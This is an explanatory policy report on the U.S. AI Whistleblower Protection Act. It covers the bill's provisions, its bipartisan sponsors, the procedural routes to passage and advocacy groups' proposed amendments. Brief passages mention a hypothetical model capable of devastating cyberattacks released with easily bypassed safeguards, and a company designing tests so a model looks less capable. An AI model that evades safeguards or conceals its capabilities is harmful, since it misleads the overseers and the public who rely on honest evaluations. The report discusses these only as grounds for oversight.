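# The AI Whistleblower Protection Act in Congress: Who Supports It and Whether It Can Pass

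## What is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, and where does it stand?

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is a bill in the United States Congress that would bar employers from punishing people who report dangers or violations of law involving artificial intelligence (AI). The Senate version is S. 1792, and the House companion is H.R. 3460. As of early December 2026, neither has become law, and both will lapse when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

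Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced the Senate version on 15 May 2025. U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) lists five other senators with him: Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, and Democrats Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. The Senate referred the bill that day to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP). California Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the House companion, H.R. 3460, on the same date. The House referred it to the Committee on Education and Workforce (U.S. Congress, 2025).

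Few members have signed on since. In May 2026, the legislation tracker BillTrack50 listed seven Senate sponsors, three Republicans and four Democrats. The only later addition was Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat. In March 2026, it listed eight House sponsors, two Republicans (Obernolte and John Moolenaar) and six Democrats. Legisletter's tracking page *S. 1792*, last updated in June 2026, reported that the Senate bill had gone 258 days without a new cosponsor.

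There is even less record of committee activity. In June, Legisletter still showed referral as the only action on S. 1792, with no floor debate. PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* page listed no hearing, committee work or amendment linked to the bill in July, though such trackers can miss things. For the House companion, Bill Sponsor's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* showed introduction, referral and no votes as of January 2026.

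### What the bill would do

The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. It would bar employers from firing, demoting, suspending, threatening, blacklisting, harassing or otherwise discriminating against them for making a protected report, or for testifying or helping in an official investigation that follows from one.

The bill would protect reports of two kinds of problems. An "AI security vulnerability" is a security lapse that could let someone, including a foreign entity, steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology. An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law in the development, deployment or use of AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. A worker who reasonably believes they are reporting one of these would be protected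 even if they turn out to be wrong.

The bill protects workers only if they report to certain people or bodies. Outside the company, they can go to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, or any member or committee of Congress. Inside it, they can tell a supervisor, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or stop the misconduct. Journalists and watchdog groups are not on the list, as the legal researchers Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*.

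A worker who suffers retaliation would first file a complaint with the Secretary of Labor, under the procedure and rules of proof that Congress wrote for airline workers in 2000. The worker would have to show that the report was a "contributing factor" in the retaliation. In their analysis *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), who support the bill, count this standard as best practice. The employer could still win by showing, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. If the Secretary reached no final decision within 180 days, and the worker had not caused the delay in bad faith, the worker could sue in federal district court and have a jury hear the case.

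The deadlines are more complicated than most summaries suggest. A worker must sue within six years of the retaliation or three years of learning the key facts, and never after ten years. Gitau and colleagues read this as whichever of the first two dates is later. The bill doesn't say so, but the ten-year limit would have no purpose on any other reading. These limits apply to lawsuits, however, and the airline procedure gives a worker only 90 days to file the initial complaint with the Labor Department. Nothing in the bill clearly replaces that deadline, so a worker who relied on the longer limits might miss it.

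A worker who wins would get the job back with full seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. The Secretary or the court could add other remedies. No contract or company policy could waive these rights, and an employer could not force a worker into arbitration before the worker seeks relief. The bill would not set safety standards for AI companies or require tests or filings from them. Bullock and Arnold argue that a company could comply simply by not retaliating.

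### The gap in existing law and the OpenAI dispute

Most American whistleblower protection for private-sector workers covers reports that an employer has broken a particular law, but much of what worries people inside AI companies is not clearly illegal. Bullock and Arnold give the example of a company that learns from internal tests that its new model can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks, then releases it anyway with safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around. A prosecutor might find a charge after a disaster, but an employee who warned the government beforehand could not count on any protection.

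In June 2025, the most important statute for AI workers was California's general whistleblower law, which covers only reports of legal violations. California has since enacted SB 53, which protects some employees of frontier AI developers who report catastrophic risks, but most AI workers elsewhere still lack protection for reporting dangers that break no law. Federal employees already have similar protection for reporting "substantial and specific" dangers, as do railroad workers who report hazardous conditions.

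Congress has long written whistleblower law one industry at a time. In *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, Luskin traces this practice through nuclear energy in 1978, airlines in 2000 and Wall Street in 2010. A dispute over paperwork prompted the proposal to cover AI.

In May 2024, news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign exit agreements with nondisclosure and nondisparagement terms. Employees who refused stood to lose company equity they had already earned. The terms would have indefinitely barred former staff from criticising OpenAI, even on the basis of public facts. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he was risking at nearly $2 million.

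OpenAI apologised quickly and promised not to enforce the terms. That resolved the issue for the people who had signed, but as Bullock and Arnold observe, it did not change the law, and any other AI company could write similar agreements. Even a clause that a court would refuse to enforce can keep people quiet, because few employees want to risk being sued by a former employer.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated.

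The next month, Grassley's office obtained a letter that whistleblowers had sent to the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, alleging that OpenAI's agreements were illegal. According to Luskin, the letter alleged that the agreements made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, required the company's approval before disclosures to federal authorities, and made workers give up whistleblower compensation. OpenAI has since said that it fixed the agreements. Grassley wrote to OpenAI, citing the letter and a press report that the company had hurried safety testing of its GPT-4o model to meet a launch date. He introduced the bill the following May.

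The bill would address only part of the OpenAI dispute. It would void any part of an exit agreement that waived the new rights, so a former employee could report a serious danger to Congress or a regulator even if the agreement forbade it. It would not protect general public criticism of a former employer, which the 2024 agreements also forbade.

### How a bill like this becomes law

Both chambers must pass the same text, and the president must then sign it or let it become law unsigned. Two thirds of each chamber can override a veto. Most bills never get out of committee.

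When a member introduces a bill, the chamber refers it to the committee that handles its subject. Grassley's bill deals with employment, so the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* names HELP, rather than the committee Grassley chairs, as the one with jurisdiction. A committee's chair usually decides whether a bill gets a hearing, where witnesses testify, and then a markup, where members amend the bill and vote on sending it to the full chamber. No rule requires the chair to hold either.

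Having many cosponsors does not ensure that a bill gets out of committee. The Raise the Wage Act had 169 cosponsors on Legisletter's list of related labour bills but had gone no further than referral to Education and Workforce, the same committee that holds H.R. 3460. The Modern Worker Empowerment Act had 23 and had reached the House calendar, the queue of bills ready for the floor. Party probably explains this better than the number of cosponsors does, since the House has a Republican majority and the Raise the Wage Act is a Democratic bill, while the Modern Worker Empowerment Act is a Republican one.

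The bill would be harder to pass on the Senate floor. A simple majority can pass a bill, but senators can keep debating it until three fifths of the full Senate, normally 60 of 100, vote to end debate, a step called cloture. Republicans began this Congress with 53 seats, so even if all of them backed a contested bill, it would need seven votes from outside the party. Cloture also takes time. After a senator files the motion, the Senate can't vote on it until the second day it is in session, and up to 30 more hours of debate can follow. An opponent can force this process twice, first on whether to take up the bill and then on the bill itself.

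Unanimous consent avoids all of this. A senator asks that the bill pass, and it passes without a recorded vote if nobody objects. The same request can release a bill from its committee, so S. 1792 would not need a markup first. But a single senator can block the bill this way, and because party leaders normally check with every office beforehand, the objection may never be made in public.

The House can also pass bills quickly by suspending its rules. This procedure limits debate to 40 minutes, bars floor amendments and requires two thirds of those voting, or 290 votes if all 435 members vote. Majority leaders decide which bills are considered this way, and they can choose one that no committee has reported. Uncontroversial bills commonly become law by passing the House under suspension and the Senate by unanimous consent, which is the fastest route for a bill with little time left.

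House members can also bypass both a committee and the leadership with a discharge petition. Once a bill has been in committee for 30 legislative days (days on which the House formally meets), members may start collecting signatures to force it to the floor. They need 218, a majority of the full House. If all eight House sponsors of H.R. 3460 signed, they would need 210 more, and the bill would still face the 60-vote threshold in the Senate.

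The whistleblower proposal could also pass as part of a larger bill. Congress treats a few measures as "must-pass", above all government funding and the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence policy bill it passes every year. Members try to attach smaller proposals to these bills because colleagues who would never spend floor time on the small proposal will vote for the large one. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that in November 2026 banks, utilities and other industries were asking Congress to use the defence bill to extend legal protections for companies that share information about cyber threats. A whistleblower provision could be added to the defence bill in the same way, or to a broad federal AI law such as the Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and Representative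 Lori Trahan released in June 2026. The provision would then not need a separate vote on final passage, but its supporters would have to persuade the people who control the larger bill's text, and it would fail if that bill failed.

Any of these routes would have to be completed before noon on 3 January 2027, when every bill that has not cleared both chambers expires. Congress is now in its lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress, and can still pass laws. Newsroom America reported three Senate bills on the House floor listing for 30 November 2026, one of them a separate whistleblower measure for contractors. If the bill expires, a sponsor can reintroduce the same text when the new Congress meets, but it will get a new number and a new committee referral, and will start with no cosponsors.

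The table lists what each route requires before a bill goes to the president. Standalone passage, in which the bill is voted on by itself, requires a route through each chamber, so a House-only method must be combined with a Senate-only one.

| Route | Votes or consents needed |
|---|---|
| Committee and ordinary floor votes | A majority in each committee; a House majority; normally 60 senators to end debate, then a Senate majority |
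| Unanimous consent (Senate only) | No objection from any senator |
| Suspension of the rules (House only) | Leadership agreement to schedule the bill; two thirds of those voting |
| Discharge petition (House only) | 218 signatures, then majority votes on the floor |
| Annual defence bill | Agreement to include the provision; then passage of the whole defence bill, normally with 60 senators to end debate |
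| Larger federal AI law | Agreement to include the provision; then passage of the whole AI law, normally with 60 senators to end debate |
| Reintroduction from January 2027 | A sponsor in each chamber to start again; then the votes for any route above |

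## Why do Republicans and Democrats sponsor the bill together?

Most of those routes need votes from both parties, and the bill has had sponsors from both since its first day. The sponsors disagree about how far the government should regulate AI, but they can support the bill without settling that, because it would protect people who report problems and leave Congress and regulators to argue later about what to do with the reports. Four sponsors gave their reasons when the bill came out. For most of the others, the best evidence is their other work on technology, and any motive inferred from that is a guess, though sometimes a fairly safe one.

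### Grassley and whistleblower law

Grassley's reasons are the easiest to document, because he has been writing whistleblower law for forty years. In 1986 he wrote amendments to the False Claims Act, a Civil War law against defrauding the government. Grassley says the amendments strengthened whistleblowers' protections and financial rewards, which can reach 30 percent of what the government recovers. His office puts recoveries since 1986 at about $85 billion in *Grassley Celebrates National Whistleblower Appreciation Day* (2026). He also co-wrote the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which covers federal employees, according to Pearlman and Kopple's *Senator Grassley Seeks to Form Whistleblower Caucus*.

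The OpenAI dispute fitted a complaint Grassley had been making for years. In his August 2024 letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, he wrote that he had warned about restrictive nondisclosure agreements for over a decade. The letter's footnotes support this, though the earlier cases they cite, from 2014 and 2017, concerned gag terms inside government. His questions to Altman were mostly about whether information was reaching federal officials. He asked how many employees had sought OpenAI's permission to disclose something to federal authorities since 2023, and whether the company had allowed it. He also asked how many SEC investigations the company had faced.

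In a June 2025 interview excerpted by his office, Sen. Chuck Grassley said that AI insiders had come to him wanting to expose things that weren't right. He also made a case for the bill that other Republicans could use, saying that he believes in free enterprise but sees government as a legitimate referee within it, and that the bill would not end companies' right to confidentiality.

Grassley also has a national security interest. In April 2026 he and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to nine AI companies to ask how they guard against Chinese espionage, according to Banks's office (*Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*, 2026). The bill addresses the same worry by protecting people who report security lapses.

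### The other senators

Sen. Chris Coons sees whistleblowers as one of several sources of information about technology companies that Congress should open up. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a release from his office, quotes him as worried that these companies know far more about the risks of their products than regulators, independent researchers or the public do. The release links the bill to his Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, another bipartisan proposal to get information out of technology companies.

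Brian Schatz gave a similar reason in *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, the release Sen. Chuck Grassley's office put out with the bill. He said AI is developing fast and Congress needs to know about the risks. In July 2024, before Grassley wrote to Altman, Schatz and four other senators wrote to OpenAI. Whistleblower Network News reported that they asked the company to commit to not enforcing its nondisparagement agreements and to remove any other terms that could penalise employees for raising concerns.

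The release names Amy Klobuchar, Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley as cosponsors but does not quote them. Klobuchar has long pushed for tougher competition rules for the largest technology companies, and in 2021 she and Grassley introduced a bill to stop dominant online platforms from favouring their own products. She also wrote the TAKE IT DOWN Act with Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, which makes platforms remove intimate images posted without consent, including ones made with AI. The whistleblower bill is easy for her to join because it would make technology companies more answerable and Grassley is leading it.

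Blackburn wrote her best-known technology bill, the Kids Online Safety Act, with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. It would require online platforms to take steps against harms to minors. She backs whistleblowers probably because she doesn't trust technology companies to disclose such harms themselves.

Hawley seems to share that distrust, and he would go much further than the whistleblower bill. His AI Risk Evaluation Act, also written with Blumenthal, would make developers submit their most advanced systems to a federal testing programme before deploying them. Hawley and Bill Cassidy, the Louisiana Republican who chairs the Senate HELP Committee, have also questioned Anthropic about its chatbot, asking whether the company has procedures to track "adverse events" and what it does with the safety information it collects. In a companion letter to OpenAI, Cassidy (2025) also asked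 about age verification. Employees could often answer these questions better than a press office, which may be part of the bill's appeal to Hawley.

Elissa Slotkin, the only senator to join the sponsors later, is a former CIA analyst. Her background suggests that she joined for national security reasons, but this is a guess.

### Obernolte and Lieu in the House

Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu led the House's bipartisan AI task force in the previous Congress, so they had already worked together before they introduced H.R. 3460. In Grassley's release, Obernolte presents the bill mainly as a security measure. He mentions people who report AI security vulnerabilities, AI embedded in infrastructure, and protecting the integrity of AI systems, but does not mention exit agreements or companies that break the law.

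Rep. Ted Lieu's approach is to collect ideas that both parties already accept. In April 2026, he and Obernolte introduced the American Leadership in AI Act, which combines more than 20 bipartisan proposals, according to his office in *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (2026). CNBC reported that the bill includes whistleblower protections and avoids two of the harder questions, whether to override state AI laws and whether to require testing of AI in places such as critical infrastructure. Lieu said the bill "is not designed to be controversial" and that he wanted to get something done this term.

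So Lieu, at least, considers whistleblower protection an easy part of AI policy. Obernolte has since taken on the harder parts too, in a draft with Lori Trahan that Roll Call covered in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

### What the sponsors agree on

Republicans and Democrats can sponsor the bill together while agreeing on very little AI policy. It would not create an agency, set a technical standard or require a licence to build or release a model. The Labor Department already handles retaliation complaints from other industries and would handle those from the AI industry too. LawAI, a legal research institute, calls protections of this kind "minimally burdensome, easy to implement and enforce".

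Members who want strict federal rules can support the bill because reports from insiders would help show which rules are needed. Members who think most rules are premature can also support it, since waiting to regulate is safer if Congress will hear about serious problems early. Neither group has to persuade the other about regulation, at least until an insider reports a serious problem.

The bill's text also helps, because it protects people who report several kinds of problem. Sponsors worried about China can point to the protection for reporting security lapses, those worried about unsafe products to the one for reporting "substantial and specific" dangers, and those who want companies to obey existing law to the one for reporting violations. The public statements fit this fairly well, since Obernolte stresses security lapses, Coons stresses dangers, and Schatz mentions all three.

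The sponsors have said less about the bill's remedies. None of the four quoted in Grassley's release mentions double back pay or the ban on forced arbitration. Republicans and Democrats often disagree about employment rules like the arbitration ban, whatever they think about AI. There is good evidence that the sponsors agree on the bill's purpose, but much less that other Republicans would accept its remedies.

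### How broad is the coalition?

The coalition is small and less evenly split between the parties than it was at the start. The latest lists show seven senators and eight House members as sponsors, 15 of the 535 members of Congress. The bill began with four Republicans and four Democrats across the two chambers and now has five Republicans and ten Democrats.

John Moolenaar of Michigan is the only Republican who has signed on since the bill was introduced. He joined three weeks later, in June 2025, according to U.S. Congress records. He has led the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party since 2024, so the risk of foreign theft probably matters to him, as it does to Obernolte.

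BillTrack50 lists five Democrats who have joined Lieu: Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, Josh Harder and Mike Levin of California, and Eugene Vindman of Virginia. Gottheimer signed on in August 2025 and Vindman in October. The other three seem to have joined by early January 2026, when Bill Sponsor's record already showed Democrats from their states. In the Senate, Slotkin signed on around September 2025, based on Legisletter's count of days without a new cosponsor. No one seems to have joined in either chamber after the bill's first eight months.

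Few of the sponsors are in a position to move the bill. Five of the original six senators sit on the Judiciary Committee, which Grassley chairs, but the bill went to HELP. By Legisletter's count in June 2026, Hawley was the only one of HELP's 23 members who had signed on. Cassidy had not, and neither had Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who leads the committee's minority. In the House, the sponsors include neither Tim Walberg, the Michigan Republican who chairs Education and Workforce, nor Bobby Scott of Virginia, its senior Democrat.

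The top party leaders aren't among the sponsors either, but this is less significant because they cosponsor few bills. Klobuchar and Lieu hold lower leadership posts, but Democrats control neither chamber. Grassley is the Senate's president pro tempore, a senior but largely ceremonial office. John Thune, the majority leader, decides which bills reach the floor.

The bill has not drawn in even the senators best known for supporting whistleblowers. Sen. Chuck Grassley founded a Senate whistleblower caucus about a decade ago. *Grassley Leads Bipartisan Group of Senators in Launching*, from his office, lists its first members, five Republicans and five Democrats. Six of the nine besides Grassley are still in the Senate, and none of them was sponsoring the AI bill as of May 2026. Two of the six, Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin and Ed Markey of Massachusetts, sit on the HELP Committee, as does Banks,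 who signed the espionage letter with Grassley. These three would be obvious people to ask if the sponsors were still recruiting.

Markey's absence is especially odd because he has proposed whistleblower protections before. Hansen, a reporter for the trade publication MeriTalk, notes that Markey's AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, which died in committee, included some.

More members care about the issue than sponsor the bill. In August 2024, Trahan and Senator Elizabeth Warren, both Massachusetts Democrats, questioned OpenAI about its treatment of whistleblowers, The Verge reported. Neither sponsors the bill, although Trahan's draft with Obernolte has its own whistleblower section.

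In October 2026, after OpenAI fired three safety researchers, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas asked the company to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. OpenAI says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*).

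Every signer was a Democrat, so the letter is not evidence of wider Republican support. The lawmakers objected to OpenAI firing people for sharing information with an outside safety group. The bill does not protect reports to such groups, so it might not provide what the lawmakers asked for.

### Does bipartisan sponsorship mean the bill will pass?

Bipartisan sponsorship could mean that the bill would pass easily if it came to a vote. Congress has passed whistleblower laws for one industry after another, as Luskin points out. In July 2026, Grassley said the Senate had passed another whistleblower bill, which he sponsored with Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, to strengthen protections for federal contractors' employees. Lawmakers also seem more open to regulating AI development than they were, though they may not act quickly, according to McDaniel's *Congress is under pressure to act on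 AI* (2026).

The TAKE IT DOWN Act is the best precedent among AI bills. Legisletter lists 21 Senate cosponsors for it. It passed the Senate by unanimous consent in February 2025 and the House by 409 votes to 2 in April. The president signed it in May, four days after Grassley introduced the whistleblower bill.

On the other hand, a member can sponsor a bill without using floor time or giving up another priority. Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members had introduced dozens of AI bills in the two chambers by September 2026. Most of them will expire when this Congress ends, including many with sponsors from both parties. Legisletter lists two cosponsors for Hawley's AI Risk Evaluation Act, which has not advanced since September 2025.

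The whistleblower bill has six cosponsors, which puts it between those two but closer to Hawley's. Cosponsor counts are weak evidence of its chances. Popular bills attract cosponsors, so the TAKE IT DOWN Act's 21 may be a sign that it was already likely to pass rather than a reason it passed. That bill's subject was also easier to campaign on, and First Lady Melania Trump campaigned for it.

Strong bipartisan support does not guarantee that a bill will pass, and three of this bill's seven Senate sponsors have had bipartisan technology bills of their own stall. Klobuchar and Grassley's competition bill cleared the Judiciary Committee by 16 votes to 6 in January 2022 but never got a vote on the Senate floor. Blackburn's Kids Online Safety Act passed the Senate by 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. Both bills would have imposed far more on companies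 than this one would, and both faced heavy lobbying, so this bill's prospects may be better than those examples suggest.

Whistleblowing can also turn partisan. In May 2026, Democrats on the House Judiciary Committee sent a letter criticising Grassley's help for FBI whistleblowers. Grassley (2026) answered with a Senate floor speech titled *Democrat Attacks Against Whistleblowers Are a Disgrace*. There is no sign that the dispute cost the AI bill a Democratic sponsor, but it suggests that the two parties' support for whistleblowers depends partly on who is being accused. At least for now, the parties find it easier to agree on protecting whistleblowers who accuse AI companies than those who accuse the FBI.

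Outsiders can't easily tell how hard the sponsors are working for the bill. When Grassley listed his whistleblower work in July 2026, he mentioned the AI bill in half a sentence, alongside two other new proposals. But Sayidali and colleagues report that he and Coons had proposed nearly the same text in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. That is more than most sponsors do, although senators file hundreds of amendments to that bill each year and most are not adopted.

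Bipartisan sponsorship is probably better evidence of how the Senate would vote than of whether it will vote. A bill with Hawley, Blackburn, Klobuchar and Schatz behind it is unlikely to split the Senate neatly by party. The TAKE IT DOWN Act and Grassley's contractor bill, which both passed the Senate in this Congress, each had a sponsor who led his party on the relevant committee. Cruz chaired the committee that handled the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and Peters is the senior Democrat on the committee that deals with federal contracting. The whistleblower bill's only sponsor on HELP is Hawley, who leads neither side of the committee, though two cases are too few to establish that a bill needs such a sponsor to get a vote.

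## Which advocacy groups support the bill, and what do they want changed?

Only one of the bill's sponsors sits on the HELP Committee, so outside groups have tried to persuade its chairman, Bill Cassidy. Sen. Chris Coons's office named six early endorsers: the National Whistleblower Center, the Government Accountability Project, The Anti-Fraud Coalition, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode AI and the Center for AI Policy. On 10 June 2025, less than four weeks after the bill was introduced, 22 groups wrote to Cassidy asking him to prioritize passing it. All of the early endorsers signed except the Center for AI Policy.

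The groups argued in their letter that employees, rather than regulators, have consistently been among the first to warn about the technologies they build. In passages that Senator Chuck Grassley's office published, the groups added that many of these warnings concerned conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal", and that fear of retaliation keeps others quiet. They also called AI transparency a matter of national security.

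The groups didn't ask for a hearing, a date or any change to the text. That probably made it easier for 22 quite different organisations to sign, but it also left Cassidy with no specific request to accept or refuse.

### Who signed, and what they bring

The grouping below is rough, since several signers would fit in more than one row.

| Type of group | Signers of the June 2025 letter |
|---|---|
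| Whistleblower and anti-fraud | National Whistleblower Center, Government Accountability Project, The Anti-Fraud Coalition, Psst.org, The Signals Network |
| AI safety and policy | Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode AI, Secure AI Project |
| Labour and consumer | National Employment Law Project, Working Partnerships USA, CoFund, National Consumers League |
| Family, youth and child safety | National Decency Coalition, NoSo November, Design It For Us Coalition, Young People's Alliance, Center for Youth and AI |
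| Technology accountability and digital rights | Center for Democracy & Technology, Center for Humane Technology, Demand Progress, Public Knowledge, The Tech Oversight Project |

The whistleblower groups know retaliation law best and have the closest ties to Grassley. Smulison writes in *NWC Launches Congressional Survey on the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the National Whistleblower Center helped Grassley draft the bill. The center's chairman, Stephen Kohn, is a partner in a law firm that represents whistleblowers. Firms like his would gain clients under a law that makes losing employers pay legal costs, but they would gain less than they do from the False Claims Act because this bill offers whistleblowers no share of the money the government recovers.

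AI safety groups want the information about AI risks that whistleblowers can provide. Bullock and Arnold noted in mid-2025 that the government's other ways of learning about these risks, such as safety tests before release and outside audits, were mostly voluntary in the United States. These groups also hear from people inside the companies. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) quotes anonymous AI workers from a survey. One expected official reporting to bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. Another knew of no government channel and believed that using one would have broken a confidentiality agreement. The brief doesn't say how many people responded, so the quotations don't show how common these problems are.

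Labour groups know how workers use retaliation remedies and limits on forced arbitration, and the bill would extend both to another industry. Their support could put off some Republicans. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* acknowledges that some people have seen whistleblower laws as pro-labour and Democratic, though conservative distrust of large technology companies has made that less of an obstacle. Neither the AFL-CIO, the largest union federation, nor any major conservative think tank signed the letter.

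Family and youth groups want evidence of harm to children, which companies often hold in internal research. These groups can also appeal to members of Congress such as Marsha Blackburn, who care more about children's safety online than about dangerous AI models. But the bill might give them less than they hope for. An employee who reported research showing that a chatbot made teenagers lonelier would be protected only if they reasonably believed that the company had broken federal law or failed to deal with a "substantial and specific" danger.

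The technology accountability groups are good at rallying public pressure. Demand Progress, for example, reported in late 2025 that its campaign against a federal ban on state AI laws had produced more than 61,000 petition actions to Congress.

### Who is still campaigning for it

The National Whistleblower Center is the most visible campaigner for the bill. In October 2026 its website listed the bill first among its campaigns, and supporters can use its *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* page to write to their senators. The group has also begun asking members of Congress whether they support the bill and publishing their positions in an online tracker. Smulison, who writes for the group, says the bill is stalled in committee and that the answers will help the group decide whom to lobby. A tracker makes sense because most members have taken no public position on the bill, but they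 can ignore a survey as easily as a request to cosponsor.

Two organisations that did not sign the letter are now doing the most detailed work on the bill's text. The AI Whistleblower Initiative helps AI insiders find lawyers, money and confidential technical advice, and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA) is a think tank.

Several other supporters have focused on defending state AI laws. Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a December 2025 letter from whistleblower advocates to congressional leaders, opposed any federal measure that would override those laws. Tech Oversight supports the whistleblower bill but is campaigning on this issue against Jay Obernolte, the bill's most useful House sponsor. In June 2026 it published a poll of voters in his district, in which 56 percent opposed his efforts to weaken California's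 laws on catastrophic AI risk (Tech Oversight, 2026).

Signing a letter takes little work, and it is unclear how many of the remaining groups have done anything for the bill since. The Center for AI Policy co-wrote the June 2025 brief with CARMA and two other groups but was not a partner in the 2026 proposals.

### A ban on silencing agreements

The AI Whistleblower Initiative and CARMA published twelve proposed changes to the bill on 15 July 2026. Gitau and colleagues, who wrote the proposals, want Congress to pass the bill, ideally with these changes. In August, three of the four authors highlighted three problems for a wider audience: agreements that silence workers, the exclusion of unpaid outside testers, and the threat of losing equity.

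The bill would make silencing agreements unenforceable against protected reports, but companies could still ask employees to sign them. Sayidali and colleagues argue that this protection comes too late for a worker still deciding whether to report. They cite a March 2026 finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, that broad agreements discourage reporting even when unenforceable.

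Their model is SEC Rule 21F-17, which makes it a violation to impose a silencing agreement, even if the agreement silences no one. The SEC brought a record number of cases under this rule in fiscal year 2024, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty. The July draft would similarly bar AI employers from imposing or maintaining any agreement that a worker could reasonably read as forbidding a protected report.

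This change would fix the problem that started the dispute with OpenAI. It concerns employment contracts, so it probably would not involve another committee. Companies might object because they would have to find and rewrite old agreements, not just refrain from retaliating. But they must already let employees report to the SEC, so many would only need to widen an existing exception in their agreements.

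Enforcement is a harder problem. The SEC has its own investigators and can impose penalties, while the bill relies on workers to file complaints after retaliation. A ban on silencing agreements would do much less without a fine and an agency willing to look for violations, so it also needs the July proposal for civil penalties.

### Protection for unpaid outside testers

AI companies let outside researchers test their models, often through unpaid partnerships. A tester might discover that a company had reported only favourable results, or had designed a test to make a model look less capable than it was. The bill covers a company's employees and independent contractors, so it would probably not protect an unpaid tester if the company responded by cutting off their access.

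Gitau and colleagues want the bill to cover anyone who has a written agreement with a company giving them access to a non-public AI system or related safety information. These testers could go straight to federal court when a complaint to the Labor Department made no sense. The change would protect invited evaluators, but probably not academics who test public models on their own, a group Sayidali and colleagues also worry about.

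The paper relies on laws that protect employees of federal contractors, and on *Lawson v. FMR LLC*, a 2014 Supreme Court decision that extended a corporate fraud law to employees of a public company's contractors. These precedents show that Congress and the courts will protect people who do not work directly for the organisation they report. However, they mainly deal with retaliation by the worker's own employer. An AI company that ends a tester's access is not the tester's employer, and remedies such as reinstatement and double back pay would do little for someone it never paid.

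This change could also complicate the bill's path through committee. A dispute over access to software looks less like employment law, so the committees that handle technology or the courts might want a say. That is more likely in the House, where the Speaker can send a bill to several committees, than in the Senate, where the bill's main subject usually decides which committee gets it. Companies might also invite fewer testers to limit their new liability, which would leave the public knowing less.

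### Equity as retaliation

Daniel Kokotajlo stood to lose far more in OpenAI equity than in a few months' salary. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported pay data in which the median Anthropic engineer earns about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. Employees at private companies can often sell their shares only in sales the company arranges, so their employer can threaten them even after they have earned the shares.

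The bill's double back pay might include lost equity, but courts have disagreed about how to treat it. The July draft would add equity to the definition of back pay, which could add roughly $490,000 to $635,000 to an award for each year of lost pay, based on the figures above. The August article proposes a different fix, a sentence that would explicitly make taking back equity a form of retaliation. The two changes would work well together, since the July draft would help compensate workers for equity taken in retaliation.

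Both changes would keep the bill within employment law. Both would make it more expensive for companies to lose a case, but the July version would also require courts to value shares that may have no market price, so the August sentence is probably easier to pass. The bill already bans discrimination "in any other manner", so a company would find it awkward to argue that it should still be allowed to confiscate a whistleblower's shares.

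### Are these tools already in federal law?

Sayidali and colleagues respond to the objection that such changes are too demanding by arguing that they are modest, well tested and "already found elsewhere in federal law". This argument is strong for silencing agreements, where the SEC has a working rule and a record of penalties. It is weaker for outside testers, because the contractor laws protect people in a different position. It is weakest for equity, because the same group writes in its July paper that existing whistleblower statutes do not explicitly account for it. However, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the corporate fraud law passed after Enron's collapse, has a broad rule that a worker must be made whole.

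The other nine changes vary even more. The likely costs in this table are inferences from each proposal's subject.

| Proposed change | Closest existing model | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Protect reports of a danger however the company responded | Law for federal employees | Companies lose a defence |
| Cover violations of state AI laws | Law for federal employees | Brings in the dispute over state AI laws |
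| Protect workers who refuse illegal orders or help a colleague report | Law for federal employees | Small |
| Fine companies up to 1 percent of worldwide revenue per violation | None cited for a fine of this size | Strong company opposition |
| Make deliberate retaliation a crime | Oklahoma and California law; a narrow federal crime | Company opposition; Judiciary committees may claim a role |
| Presume retaliation if punishment follows within 90 days | California law | More cases that employers must disprove |
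| Protect workers' visas | A proposed bill, the POWER Act | Brings in immigration and the committees that handle it |
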